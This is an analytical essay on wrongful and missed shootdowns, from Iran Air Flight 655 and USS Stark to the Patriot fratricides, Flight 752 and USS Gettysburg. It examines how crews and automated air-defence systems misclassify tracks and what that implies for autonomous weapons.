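Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai four minutes later. The Airbus A300 was 27 minutes late on a service that ran every Sunday and Tuesday. Military aircraft share the airfield. Nobody in the control tower warned the pilot of the battle ahead, and he climbed toward 14,000 feet inside a commercial air corridor 20 nautical miles wide. His transponder sent 6760, the code the tower had assigned him. The code was in Mode III, which civil and military aircraft both use, while only military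 aircraft reply in Mode II.

The cruiser's radar picked up the airliner almost at once, at 47 miles and 900 feet. An operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy", as local orders required for every aircraft coming out of Iran. A sailor checked the airline timetable but did not find the flight. In *The Fog of War*, Cox (2018), the director of the Navy's history command, attributes this partly to the dark room, a difference in time zones and the airliner's late departure.

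At about 9:50 the sailor who supervised identification saw a Mode II reply with the code 1100. The ship's intelligence linked that code to Iranian F-14 fighters, and at least one F-14 had moved to Bandar Abbas the week before. Fogarty concluded that the reply had come from another aircraft. When the supervisor selected the airliner on his console, his equipment began to listen for replies from the airliner's position. The setting did not follow the airliner as it moved, and he did not change it for almost 90 seconds, so he was still interrogating the area around Bandar Abbas, where military aircraft were parked. Atmospheric conditions that day also carried radio signals much further than usual.

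The supervisor announced a possible F-14 over the internal voice circuit. Several crew members believed that the ship's signals intelligence room had also reported one, though the man on duty there denied it. Another sailor labelled the aircraft's symbol "F-14" on a large shared screen.

Radio operators had begun to challenge the aircraft at 9:49, on the military distress frequency and then on the civil one, but got no answer. At 9:51 the officer coordinating air defence told the flagship that an F-14 was approaching and that Vincennes would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. The admiral agreed, but told the ship to warn the aircraft first. Around this time an officer who had noticed the aircraft slowly climbing jumped up and called "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial flight. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

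Most of Captain Rogers's attention was on the gunboats. A round had jammed in the forward gun, so the ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim its aft gun, and heeled so far that books and loose equipment fell onto the deck. When the aircraft reached 20 miles, Rogers held his fire because nobody had detected the radar emissions he would have expected from an F-14.

Over the next minute and a half the reports became more urgent. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer, used every gap on the voice circuit to give updates, and by the end he was shouting. When the aircraft was somewhere between 15 and 12 miles away, he began to report that it was descending. The air defence coordinator passed this to Rogers as fact. Rogers turned the firing key at 9:54:05. Two missiles left the ship 17 seconds later and hit the airliner 8 miles away at 13,500 feet, killing all 290 people aboard.

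### The tapes and the crew's memories

The airliner never descended before the missiles struck. The table compares the ship's data with what crew members told Fogarty or reported after the action.

| | Ship's recorded data | Crew accounts |
|---|---|---|
| IFF reply | Mode III-6760 only | Mode II-1100 and Mode III-6675 |
| Altitude at 20 miles | About 10,000 feet, climbing | One operator recalled a descent beginning between 25 and 20 miles |
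| Altitude at 15 miles | About 11,000 feet, climbing | 11,000 feet (the coordinator) or 7,700 feet (an air controller) |
| Altitude at 10 miles | About 12,950 feet, climbing | 7,800 feet |
| Speed in the last minute | 380 to 385 knots | 445 to 450 knots |

Operators aboard the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, also saw the aircraft climbing with a civil code, so a fault in the Aegis data is very unlikely. One of the crew's wrong figures was an altitude of 7,800 feet. The airliner did pass through that altitude, but 33 seconds after the missiles hit it, as it fell into the sea. Fogarty thought that one controller had remembered this altitude as earlier than it was.

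The tapes do not show what Rogers and his two senior advisers had called up on their displays. The ship also recorded more than a dozen voice circuits, but the internal circuit that carried the reports of descent is not on the list of those recorded. So Fogarty had to reconstruct who reported what, and when, from the memories of people who by then knew they had helped to shoot down an airliner.

### The view from USS Sides

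Commander David Carlson, the captain of Sides, heard Vincennes call the aircraft an F-14. He had his missile radar lock on to it, because a military pilot would probably detect this and react, but the aircraft carried on. He judged that it posed no threat, because it would not pass close to Sides, it was emitting no radar signals, past experience suggested it would not attack, and he did not believe F-14s had much ability to attack ships.

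Cox goes further and writes that Carlson had recognised the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but did not report this because he assumed that Aegis gave Vincennes the better picture. Carlson claimed less in a letter he published in 1989, part of which is reproduced in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992). He called the aircraft a "non-threat" and regretted that he "did not think to push for a re-evaluation of IFF". His reasoning about what F-14s could do suggests that he had not rejected the F-14 label.

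A sailor aboard USS Sides read Flight 655's civil transponder code, saw its altitude and recognised it as a regular passenger flight. A shipmate recalled that the two of them had told the officer running the operations room, but the officer did not remember being told. The correct identification may therefore never have reached the captain of Sides.

Carlson had an easier decision than Rogers, since Sides was not in a gunfight and the airliner was passing her rather than flying straight at her. But the two captains also responded differently when radar-warning equipment detected no radar signals from the aircraft. Carlson counted this as evidence against an attack. Rogers held fire because of it when the aircraft was 20 miles away, then set it aside because an F-14 can approach with its radar switched off.

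### What the captain relied on

Rogers gave Fogarty 16 reasons for declaring the aircraft hostile and firing. The table covers all of them, with two intelligence warnings combined in one row.

| Indicator or reason | True? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| F-14s had moved to Bandar Abbas | True | This was background; airliners still flew from there |
| Iranian fighters had flown during the naval battle of 18 April | True | This too was background |
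| Intelligence had warned of attacks over the 4 July weekend and after a recent Iraqi victory | True | The warnings did not concern this aircraft in particular |
| It did not answer warnings | True, but expected of an airliner | Its crew were busy with take-off and air traffic control |
| It was closing on a constant bearing | True, but expected of an airliner | Vincennes had moved to within a mile of the corridor's centreline |
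| It was off the centreline | True, but normal for an airliner | It was about 3.4 miles off, in a corridor reaching 10 miles either side |
| It was lower than airliners usually flew | True, but expected of this airliner | It had just taken off and was climbing only to 14,000 feet |
| It was gaining speed | True, but expected of an airliner | It was accelerating in a normal climb, though the reported speed was too high |
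| It emitted no detectable radar signals | True, but expected of an airliner | The ships were unlikely to pick up its weather radar while it climbed |
| It was losing height | False | It climbed throughout |
| It sent the F-14's Mode II code | False | The code came from elsewhere |
| It was manoeuvring to attack | False | Its recorded course stayed between 202 and 211 degrees |
| F-14s could attack ships | Unproven | Cox reports that there was no intelligence of such a modification, only a judgement that it was possible |
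| The ship's defences worked less well inside 10 miles | True | This limited how long Rogers could wait |
| Nobody could identify it by eye | True | There was no fighter overhead to inspect it |

The true indicators fitted both an attacking fighter and an airliner on its way to Dubai, and only the three false ones would have distinguished between them. Even the inflated speed was ambiguous, because an Airbus normally cruises at 450 to 460 knots. Fogarty noted that F-14s making an intercept flew at 500 to 550 knots.

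The aircraft's silence on the radio was weaker evidence of hostile intent than it must have seemed. Ships arriving in the Gulf were told in a briefing that on the military distress frequency "Iranians won't answer nor will commercial aircraft". By Cox's count, seven out of ten calls from Vincennes went out on that frequency.

Behaving like an airliner also could not clear an aircraft of suspicion. The regional orders described the most serious threat as a suicide attack by a craft that seemed to be operating normally until the last moment. Admiral William Crowe, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reasoned similarly when he reviewed the case. He wrote that an attacker might prefer to use an air corridor, and might send a civil code or none at all. Each point is reasonable, but together they leave a pilot almost no way to show that he is harmless, except perhaps by staying very high.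 Fogarty thought that crews would probably not treat an aircraft above 25,000 feet as a threat, but an aircraft that has just taken off is still well below that height.

### How false reports became a justification

The Gulf rules required a ship to positively identify an aircraft before engaging it, unless the aircraft committed a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. A crew that could not identify an aircraft could therefore still shoot it down if its behaviour seemed hostile.

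Fogarty then judged Rogers on the information that had reached him. He found that Rogers had "acted in a prudent manner", given that information, the short time available and his belief that his ships were in danger. Fogarty also found that the engagement was within the rules of engagement, "[b]ased upon the information presented to Captain Rogers". The information was wrong, but it counted in Rogers's favour under this test. If someone had told him that the aircraft was climbing and sending only a civil code, and he had fired anyway, his decision would have been much harder to defend.

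The same reasoning protected the people who supplied the information. The air defence coordinator explained that he had worked with the petty officers before and "had no reason to doubt them". Rogers had the highest confidence in the coordinator, and the admiral on the flagship had confidence in Rogers. The admiral could not check the report himself because he had no working data link. He agreed because Vincennes had identified an F-14, the aircraft was inbound, and he had told the ship to warn it. His approval was not an independent check, because it relied on the same mistaken identification.

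A captain in a gunfight cannot realistically check every report, as Crowe strongly argued. Rogers had known of the threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds when he decided to fire. But judging each person only by what others told him means that nobody has to answer for the false belief they all acted on.

The 2005 rules refer to facts "known to US forces at the time", which could cover more than the captain knew. Read literally, the phrase could include the airliner's altitude in his ship's computer and the transponder code that sailors were reading aboard Sides. That would be a harsh test for a captain with less than four minutes to decide, but a fairer one for an autonomous weapon, because its designers could hardly excuse a mistake by saying that nobody had looked at the screen showing the correct altitude.

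Fogarty thought that Rogers "might not have engaged" if he had relied on Aegis data alone. That outcome was uncertain because Aegis had the altitude right but could not tell an airliner from a fighter, and Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever advertised that it could. An automatic system working from the tapes would have detected a low, silent aircraft approaching the ship from Iran, already labelled "assumed enemy". Whether it fired would have depended on how much weight its designers had given to a steady climb and a civil transponder code.

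### What the reviewing officials concluded

Fogarty found no negligence or culpable conduct by anyone in the US Navy. He held that Iran shared responsibility because it had let an airliner fly low over a battle its own boats were fighting. He recommended improving training for crowded airspace, adding an altitude reading to the large screens, and fixing the equipment that had picked up the stray IFF reply. He also recommended "no changes" to the rules of engagement.

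General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, agreed that Rogers had made the correct decision on the facts available. He was more critical of the air defence coordinator, who could have seen that the aircraft was climbing by glancing at the console in front of him. Crist thought the coordinator's last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". He gave the coordinator a mild administrative censure, though the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* attributed it to Fogarty's panel. Crist also ordered a correction to the instruction that labelled every aircraft from Iran an assumed enemy.

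Crowe disagreed about the importance of the errors. Without the F-14 label, he argued, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. He considered its position off the centreline a minor point. He doubted that the reported descent was decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles could still attack. He gave more weight to problems that Rogers could not control: the gunboats, the airfield's military use, the aircraft's closing course and lack of emissions, the unanswered warnings and the shortage of time. Crowe called Iran's actions the proximate cause of the accident.

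He also recommended dropping the censure, since the publicity would turn a private lesson into a public punishment. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci withdrew it in a memorandum that the Department of Defense released with the report. Carlucci told reporters that no single mistake was crucial and that even together they did not seem decisive. Rogers received the Legion of Merit at the end of his tour.

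Crist's view fits the sequence of events better. Rogers had already heard that the aircraft was an F-14 when he held his fire at 20 miles. The reports of descent began in the last 20 to 30 seconds before he decided to shoot. Crowe could still be right that Rogers would have fired without them, because the aircraft was also getting closer. But that argument defends the crew by seriously criticising the rules. If the errors made no difference, the rules allowed Rogers to shoot down an airliner that was climbing normally but not answering warnings, even with accurate information about its height and code. Iran had ten civilian flights scheduled out of Bandar Abbas that day, and local orders would have labelled each one an assumed enemy.

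### Iranian waters and the start of the fight

Crowe told a press conference soon after the shooting that Vincennes had been in international waters. He later admitted publicly that this was wrong. Fogarty had established that the ship entered Iranian territorial waters during the gunboat fight, but according to Cox, officials initially removed this finding from the public version of his report. The ship's radio operators had also told the approaching aircraft that the ship was in international waters.

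The rules barred US ships from Iranian waters, except in self-defence or when pursuing attackers who still posed an imminent threat. Rogers could argue that the boats had fired on his helicopter and were closing on his ships. Cox describes Vincennes's entry into Iranian waters as a violation of standing orders, and adds that the admiral who gave permission to fire did not know where the ship was. The location also affects how to interpret the boats' behaviour, since Iranian crews who turn toward two foreign warships in their own waters may be starting an attack or trying to defend those waters.

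Accounts also differ on how the ships came to be there. Fogarty recorded that the commander of a destroyer squadron had sent Vincennes north. Cox writes that Rogers moved the ship 50 miles from its assigned station, the squadron commander countermanded the move, and Rogers turned back at full speed when the helicopter reported fire. Fogarty treated that fire as hostile. According to Cox, the boats fired ten machine-gun rounds ahead of the helicopter, probably as a warning, while they were inside Iranian waters and not attacking merchant ships.

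Crowe wrote that the Iranians had started the surface battle, which the evidence only partly supports. Iranians fired the first shots of the day, at an American aircraft. But according to Cox, Vincennes fired first in the fight between the ships and the boats, and the boats then replied with ineffective machine-gun fire. Some naval officers, including captains who had been nearby, thought Rogers had created his own predicament by being aggressive.

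Rogers therefore made two judgements of hostile intent that morning, one about the gunboats and one about the airliner. The decision to fight the gunboats put his ship under a commercial air corridor, gave him a reason to expect Iranian fighters, and took his attention off the air picture when the airliner appeared. Fogarty approved each decision on the facts at the time. Because he assessed them separately, he did not consider how far the first had created the danger that seemed to justify the second.

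### Why the crew believed in a descent

Fogarty could not explain from the data why the tactical information coordinator had reported the aircraft descending when the correct altitude readings in front of him showed it climbing, so he asked the Navy for medical experts. A psychiatrist and a physiologist arrived after the formal hearings had closed. They proposed "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation. Once the coordinator was convinced that an F-14 was attacking, he may have unconsciously altered what he perceived to fit, seeing a dive because he expected an attacking fighter to dive.

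The theory explains the coordinator's certainty and his shouting. Fogarty added that the coordinator thought the officer in charge of his team was weak and inexperienced, and had taken over that officer's role. But investigators adopted the theory because they had no better explanation for the discrepancy, and nobody could test it afterwards. Fogarty also listed simpler explanations. The coordinator may have swapped the range and altitude readings on his display, or called out only a falling range, which listeners took for a falling altitude. Three other crew members supported his belief that the aircraft was descending, although Crowe was unsure whether they had reached that belief independently.

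Dotterway, an Air Force captain writing a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, found an explanation in how ships shared data. Her account draws on several interviews with Rogers. Vincennes first gave the airliner the track number 4474. Sides reported the same aircraft as 4131, and Aegis detected the duplicate and adopted 4131 without alerting anyone. This freed 4474, which another American ship then gave to a Navy A-6 attack aircraft more than 100 miles away over the Gulf of Oman. A British destroyer passed that track to Vincennes.

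As the airliner neared a range of 20 miles, Rogers asked, "What is 4474 doing?" According to Rogers, an operator typed in the number instead of selecting the symbol on the screen, and read out the figures for the A-6, which was descending from 12,000 feet at 459 knots.

The tapes partly support Rogers's account, which concerned the reuse of track number 4474. At 9:52 an operator aboard Vincennes called up track 4474 for five seconds. The record shows an aircraft 110 miles away at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. That speed is close to the 445 to 450 knots that the crew remembered, whereas the airliner never exceeded about 385. Fogarty had ruled out a mix-up because no two aircraft shared the number 4131, but that does not address the reuse of 4474.

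Dotterway's statistics add less than she claimed. She calculated the correlation between altitude and range in the ship's data, and found that it strengthened from 0.293 to 0.997 when she removed the reading for 4474. This confirms that the reading came from another aircraft, which its range already made obvious, but it does not show that anyone aboard Vincennes mistook that aircraft for the airliner. Track 4474 also disappeared from the system 40 seconds after the operator called it up, but the coordinator testified that he was still reporting a descent at 11, 10 and 9 miles. The mix-up might have started the belief that the airliner was descending, but it does not easily explain the later reports.

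Cox nevertheless presents the mix-up as fact. Dotterway concluded from it that stress had mattered less than Fogarty thought, and that the larger failure was the lack of "negative feedback", meaning checks that catch an error before it grows. The two explanations are compatible. A wrong number could have produced the first report of descent, and the crew might not have questioned it because they expected an attack.

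Her organisational criticism does not depend on the track number, and Fogarty had found much the same. Rogers had changed the ship's usual arrangement by seating his most trusted air defence officer beside him. That officer also had to talk to the flagship by radio, which left him little time to check anything. The officer who would normally have checked the air picture was inexperienced, and the tapes show him repeatedly pressing the wrong button as he tried to engage the target.

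### The aviation inquiry and the World Court

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport, conducted its own inquiry and reported in November 1988. Its investigators also found that the warship's crew had mistaken the airliner for a hostile military aircraft. They thought the pilots either had not been listening to the civil distress frequency or had not realised that the calls were for them.

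Crowe had called the pilots' failure to monitor that frequency and respond "significantly negligent". Fogarty was less critical. He found that the pilots were probably too busy with the climb and with air traffic controllers to listen, and that the challenges did not make clear which aircraft the ship was calling. Most challenges gave a course and speed, usually with an altitude, which a pilot would have had to compare with his own instruments. Vincennes could not easily have reached the pilots through the controllers either, because US ships in the Gulf had only one radio for civil frequencies, and retuning it could take an hour.

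Iran wanted the ICAO Council to condemn the United States. In March 1989 the Council deplored the shooting and attributed it to errors in identification, but did not condemn the United States. Iran took the case to the International Court of Justice that May, relying on treaties that protect civil aircraft and on a 1955 treaty of friendship with the United States. The United States disputed the Court's jurisdiction, and the two governments settled in February 1996, before any hearing on the merits. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims and expressed deep regret, without admitting legal liability. As a result, no court has decided whether an honest mistake about hostile intent excuses a state for shooting down an airliner.

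### A mechanism without a rate

The inquiry shows in detail how a wrongful shot can happen. A stray signal led the crew to mislabel the aircraft, the label changed how they interpreted its ambiguous behaviour, and the captain, short of time, acted on what they told him. The incident shows that trained people with accurate instruments can fail in this way, but not how often they do.

Fogarty's report contains some of the figures needed for an estimate. Between 2 June and 2 July 1988, US ships in the task force challenged aircraft 150 times, including 125 challenges to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. Yet air traffic controllers in Oman alone handled at least 1,775 commercial flights in one week that July. Crews therefore had a lot of practice at challenging military aircraft but very little at recognising an airliner that did not answer.

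But a captain could challenge an aircraft without judging that it had hostile intent. Nobody counted how often captains came close to firing, how often they would have been right to fire, or how many airliners crews briefly labelled as fighters before somebody noticed the altitude. The Navy convened this inquiry because a ship had shot down an airliner, and it would have had no reason to review the tapes if a captain had correctly held his fire.

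## Inquiries into missed attacks and other mistaken shootdowns

Fogarty's team investigated why a crew had fired, but twice in the previous five years American investigators had to explain why US servicemen had not fired before attackers killed them. One of those attacks, on USS Stark, led directly to the rules that Captain Rogers was working under.

### Beirut and USS Stark

In 1983 US Marines were in Beirut with a multinational force supporting the Lebanese government. At 6:20 on the morning of 23 October, a Mercedes truck twice circled the car park outside their compound at the airport, gathered speed and crashed through a barbed-wire barrier. *Rules of Engagement for Land Forces* (Martins, 1994) reports that one sentry watched the truck and then crouched in the corner of his sandbagged post. Another loaded a magazine and chambered a round, but did not fire. The truck went through a little-used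 gate, hit the ground floor of the headquarters and exploded, killing 241 Marines and sailors.

The official commission concluded that the rules of engagement had "contributed to a mind-set that detracted from the readiness" of the force to meet a terrorist threat. Martins, an Army lawyer, adds that the Marines had been given contradictory rules. After a vehicle bomb wrecked the US embassy that April, Marines guarding embassy buildings received broader rules, under which a vehicle trying to breach a barricade counted as hostile, while the Marines at the airport kept the older ones.

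"Mind-set" was an apt word, because the sentries were less ready than even the narrow rules required. The card they carried instructed them to keep a magazine in the rifle, but neither had done so. Martins thinks several causes were to blame. One man with a rifle also probably could not have stopped a heavy truck in its last few seconds. The sentries' best chance came while the truck was still circling the car park, but that would hardly count as a hostile act under any rules.

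Martins recounts that after the bombing, Marines in Beirut pinned up a cartoon in which the President asks a rifleman, who is taking aim from behind a barricade, to think through the finer points of the War Powers Act before he shoots. Within months the government had moved the Marines offshore. Unlike the cartoonist, Martins argues that rules have most of their effect before the shooting starts, because soldiers under stress do whatever repeated or powerful experience has fixed in their minds. He therefore wanted a few simple rules and a great deal of rehearsal.

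He pairs Beirut with a wrongful shot in Somalia. In February 1993, a platoon searching a village for weapons saw two men running between buildings and chased them. The platoon leader and a sergeant fired into the air to make them stop. Specialist James Mowris fired what he later called a warning shot into the dirt, and killed an unarmed man, Osman Asir. A court martial convicted Mowris of negligent homicide, but a senior officer later set the conviction aside. The panel blamed the chain of command for unclear rules, and for firing warning shots at people who were suspect only because they were running away. Warning shots are meant to reduce the risk of killing someone harmless, but Mowris had no training on his written rules and used one on a man who posed no threat.

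The missed attack that mattered most to the Navy came on 17 May 1987, when an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 of her crew. A US radar aircraft had reported the jet well beforehand, and Stark's own radar had picked it up about 70 miles out. Iraqi pilots regularly flew down the Gulf to attack ships trading with Iran, and they had never attacked an American warship. The crew noticed the jet's turn toward them only about two minutes after it happened. They detected its radar locking on, but began radio warnings only when the missiles were in flight. A lookout saw the first missile seconds before it hit. Iraq apologised and said its pilot had misidentified the ship.

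Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, who led the Navy's investigation, found that the rules had been adequate. They allowed the captain, Glenn Brindel, to warn the aircraft and then defend his ship. Sharp blamed Brindel and his watch team for failing to recognise the threat and not having the weapons ready. Brindel and the officer in charge of the operations room received reprimands and left the Navy.

The earlier rules had already permitted Brindel to fire, so the Pentagon's revision mainly changed the emphasis. But every captain who went to the Gulf afterwards knew both the new wording and what had happened to Brindel. A captain who wrongly held fire could expect to lose part of his crew and then his career. When Vincennes shot down an airliner 14 months after the attack, the Navy's inquiry found that her captain had acted prudently.

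### How an air defence system classifies a track

Stark carried Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy has used since 1980 as a ship's last defence against missiles. Phalanx could have fired without anyone judging what the Iraqi pilot intended, but the crew had left it on standby.

*Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes Phalanx's automatic mode, in which the system searches, evaluates threats, tracks them, fires and checks the result with no operator input during the engagement. The computer evaluates an object by its motion, checking whether it is getting closer, whether its speed lies between a set minimum and maximum, and whether it could still manoeuvre to hit the ship. Phalanx has no identification friend or foe (IFF) system, so it cannot recognise a friend.

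These tests work because little except a missile flies at a warship that way. When something else does, the gun may fire at it. In February 1991 the Phalanx aboard the frigate USS Jarrett fired on a cloud of chaff, the metal strips that ships launch to confuse radar, and hit the battleship that had launched it. During an exercise in 1996 a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American attack aircraft that was towing its practice target. Crews guard against such accidents mainly by choosing carefully when to switch the gun to automatic.

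Aegis, the system aboard Vincennes, covers a far larger area, where airliners and friendly jets are common. Its operators enter conditional instructions called doctrine statements. Each one describes a track by features such as range, speed, height, course and IFF reply, and sets a response, such as alerting the crew, labelling the track or firing. Aegis therefore has no single pattern that counts as a sign of attack. The crew can write a narrow statement for sea-skimming missiles during a heavy raid and remove it afterwards.

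Patriot, the US Army's main system against aircraft and missiles, sorts tracks into categories. A very fast object on a steep, falling path fits the profile of a ballistic missile. One that descends quickly toward the battery's own radar fits the profile of an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals. For aircraft, the system relies more on IFF replies and on whether they keep to agreed routes. The category determines which rules apply and how long the crew has to respond.

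*Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains that designers gave Aegis and Patriot an automatic mode to handle raids too large for human operators. People supervise the system in that mode and can override it. They can also quickly take back full control, which CNAS considers especially important when friendly aircraft are nearby. In the less automatic modes, an operator has to authorise each shot. If the operator is confused, distracted or slow, a system that needs authorisation will not fire and may let an attacker through, whereas one that the operator can only veto will fire.

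In each of these systems, people choose the target profile in advance and the computer looks for a match. Sari notes that armed forces have so far used such weapons mostly against inherently military targets, such as missiles, in places with few civilians. CNAS gives the extreme example of CAPTOR, a deep-water mine that the US Navy introduced in 1979. It used sound to target only submarines, not surface ships, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were, so a wrongful shot was very unlikely. Crowded airspace lacks these safeguards, and the same pattern-matching there has to distinguish a missile from a friendly jet returning to land.

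### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Iraq fired missiles toward Kuwait from the first day of the American-led invasion in March 2003, and US Patriot batteries were there to intercept them. In the early hours of 23 March, one of these batteries shot down a British Tornado that was descending toward its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. Both men aboard, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams, were killed.

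Britain's Ministry of Defence published the findings of its board of inquiry in 2004. The battery's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. The criteria for that classification were very broad because they had to cover the many missiles of this type in use around the world, and a jet coming down to land near the battery met them. The crew saw a symbol for a missile heading straight at them and had about a minute to decide. They sent an IFF challenge, received no reply and fired in self-defence.

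The crew could check very little in that time. The board thought the Tornado's IFF equipment had probably lost power without the pilot or navigator knowing. The battery could send IFF challenges in an encrypted military mode, but not in a simpler one, because nobody had loaded the codes. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had to reach headquarters through a neighbouring battery and lacked a wider picture of the air traffic. They had trained to recognise general types of threat, but not to spot false alarms. The board believed that if the crew had held fire a little longer, the Tornado's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it.

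It is easy to say the crew should have waited when we know the track was a Tornado. If it had been an anti-radiation missile, as the screen showed, it could have destroyed their radar and perhaps killed them while they waited. A battery can sometimes defeat such a missile by switching off its radar, which harms nobody if the track turns out to be a jet but leaves the troops the battery is guarding without protection.

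On 2 April Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala in central Iraq, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The American investigation found that the system had mistaken the jet for a ballistic missile. A crew has even less time to respond to a ballistic missile than to the weapon the Tornado resembled. IFF is also little help, because nobody expects a ballistic missile to answer a challenge, so the lack of a reply from White's aircraft did not seem odd once the computer had classified it as one.

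American pilots had noticed the danger by then. On 24 March, an American F-16 pilot fired a missile at a radar after his equipment warned him that it had locked on. The radar belonged to an American Patriot battery. The missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody. The pilot had relied on much the same indicator that Stark's crew had failed to act on.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. It found that IFF had worked poorly, that batteries lacked a shared picture of the air, and that Patriot had operated too automatically for that war. Crews had learned to trust the software, which made sense for a heavy missile attack, but the Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With some 60 Patriot units deployed, the board estimated that units had millions of chances to observe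 a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error would eventually kill someone.

### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

On 8 January 2020 Iran fired ballistic missiles at US forces in Iraq in revenge for the killing of General Qassem Soleimani. It put its air defences on alert for an American counterattack but did not close its airspace. A few hours later Flight 752 took off from Tehran for Kyiv, nearly an hour late. A mobile air defence unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards fired two missiles at it, and all 176 people aboard died. Iran denied responsibility for three days.

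Iran's Aircraft Accident Investigation Board published its final report on the shootdown of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in March 2021. The air defence unit had moved during the night, and its crew had not realigned the system to north, which left its bearings wrong by more than 100 degrees. The airliner was climbing away from Tehran's main airport, but to the operator it seemed to be coming in toward the capital from the south-west. He tried to report the track to his command centre, but the message did not get through. He then decided that the track was a threat and fired without the approval that his procedures required. He fired again about 30 seconds later.

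The general commanding the unit's parent force said that the operator had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile and had ten seconds to decide. He had longer according to the board's timeline, though still less than a minute between detecting the aircraft and firing. In that time he might have noticed that the aircraft was climbing steadily, as Flight 655 had been, and flying no faster than an airliner. Several other airliners had left the same airport that morning without being fired on.

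Iran was investigating its own armed forces, and its civil investigators depended on the military for this account. A Canadian government team that examined the case in 2021 found no evidence that anyone had planned the shootdown, but it held Iran's authorities responsible for decisions that included leaving the airspace open. A misaligned radar can explain why the airliner appeared in the wrong place, but not why a commander had put an operator beside a busy airport when that operator could lose contact with headquarters.

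### The F/A-18 shot down by USS Gettysburg

The cruiser USS Gettysburg had the same Aegis system as Vincennes, with 36 years of improvements. In December 2024 she was the air defence commander in the Red Sea for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and her escorts. The Houthis, the armed group that controls much of Yemen, had tried to hit US Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023. On the evening of 21 December, Truman's jets struck Houthi targets in Yemen. The Houthis responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than Gettysburg's crew expected.

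Shortly before midnight Greenwich time, the strike group's jets were returning to the carrier. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's investigation, reports that Gettysburg fired two missiles at two F/A-18s within about a minute. The crew of one jet saw the launch and assumed the ship was shooting at a drone, until the missile turned toward them. They ejected just before it hit and survived. The pilot of the other jet lit his afterburners and watched the missile's motor burn out before it passed one or two aircraft lengths behind him. The ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

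Gettysburg's crew had taken the jet for an anti-ship cruise missile. They believed that every friendly aircraft had already landed, and somebody had tagged the two jets "unknown" instead of "friendly". According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, many of the ship's usual checks were missing that night. The IFF system was not working, and the people on watch did not know. Link 16, the data network that shares positions between ships and aircraft, had failed repeatedly, including for about three hours that evening. The ship had reduced her radar coverage so that her helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. The radar aircraft overhead was also having problems.

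The IFF fault was particularly harmful because a missing reply looks the same on the screen whether or not the equipment is working. It is some evidence that an aircraft is not friendly only when the equipment works. The Tornado's crew had died because of a similar fault at the other end of the signal.

People with better information failed to stop the shooting. The strike group's lawyer was the first on its staff to notice that something was wrong, after seeing friendly tracks where the display had shown a cruise missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." According to Air Force Times, the officer running the watch did not order a cease-fire until almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. TWZ reports that Gettysburg's crew ignored or did not hear calls to stop.

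The investigators called the captain's decision "wrong when measured against the totality of information available" to him, and "neither responsible nor prudent". This test is stricter than the one Fogarty applied to Rogers, because it also held the captain responsible for what he could have known, including the state of his own equipment. The investigators did accept that he had lost track of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it. The Navy removed him from command in January 2025, and blacked out any other punishments in the published report.

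U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), a short summary issued with the full investigation, attributes the shootdown to too little training together, poor cohesion across the strike group and a lack of "forceful backup" (sailors speaking up when they see a superior making a mistake). The full investigation supports all of this. Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group and had taken no part in planning the strike on Yemen. But the summary does not mention the faulty IFF and data link.

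A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem was "not just a cruiser issue" but existed "across the board", and another said that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the incident correcting faults in Aegis. While a badly trained crew endangers the aircraft near its own ship, a software fault can affect every ship running the same version. A fleet of autonomous weapons would share faults in the same way.

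### The Gulf in 2026

A bigger case came soon after the war with Iran began in February 2026. *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement from CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, says that Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. It happened early on 2 March, local time, and all six aircrew ejected safely. Kuwait acknowledged the mistake, and CENTCOM said the cause was under investigation.

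No official account of the cause is publicly known. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, lists 81 US aircraft reported lost or damaged in the war. It attributes only the three F-15Es to friendly fire and gives no explanation for them.

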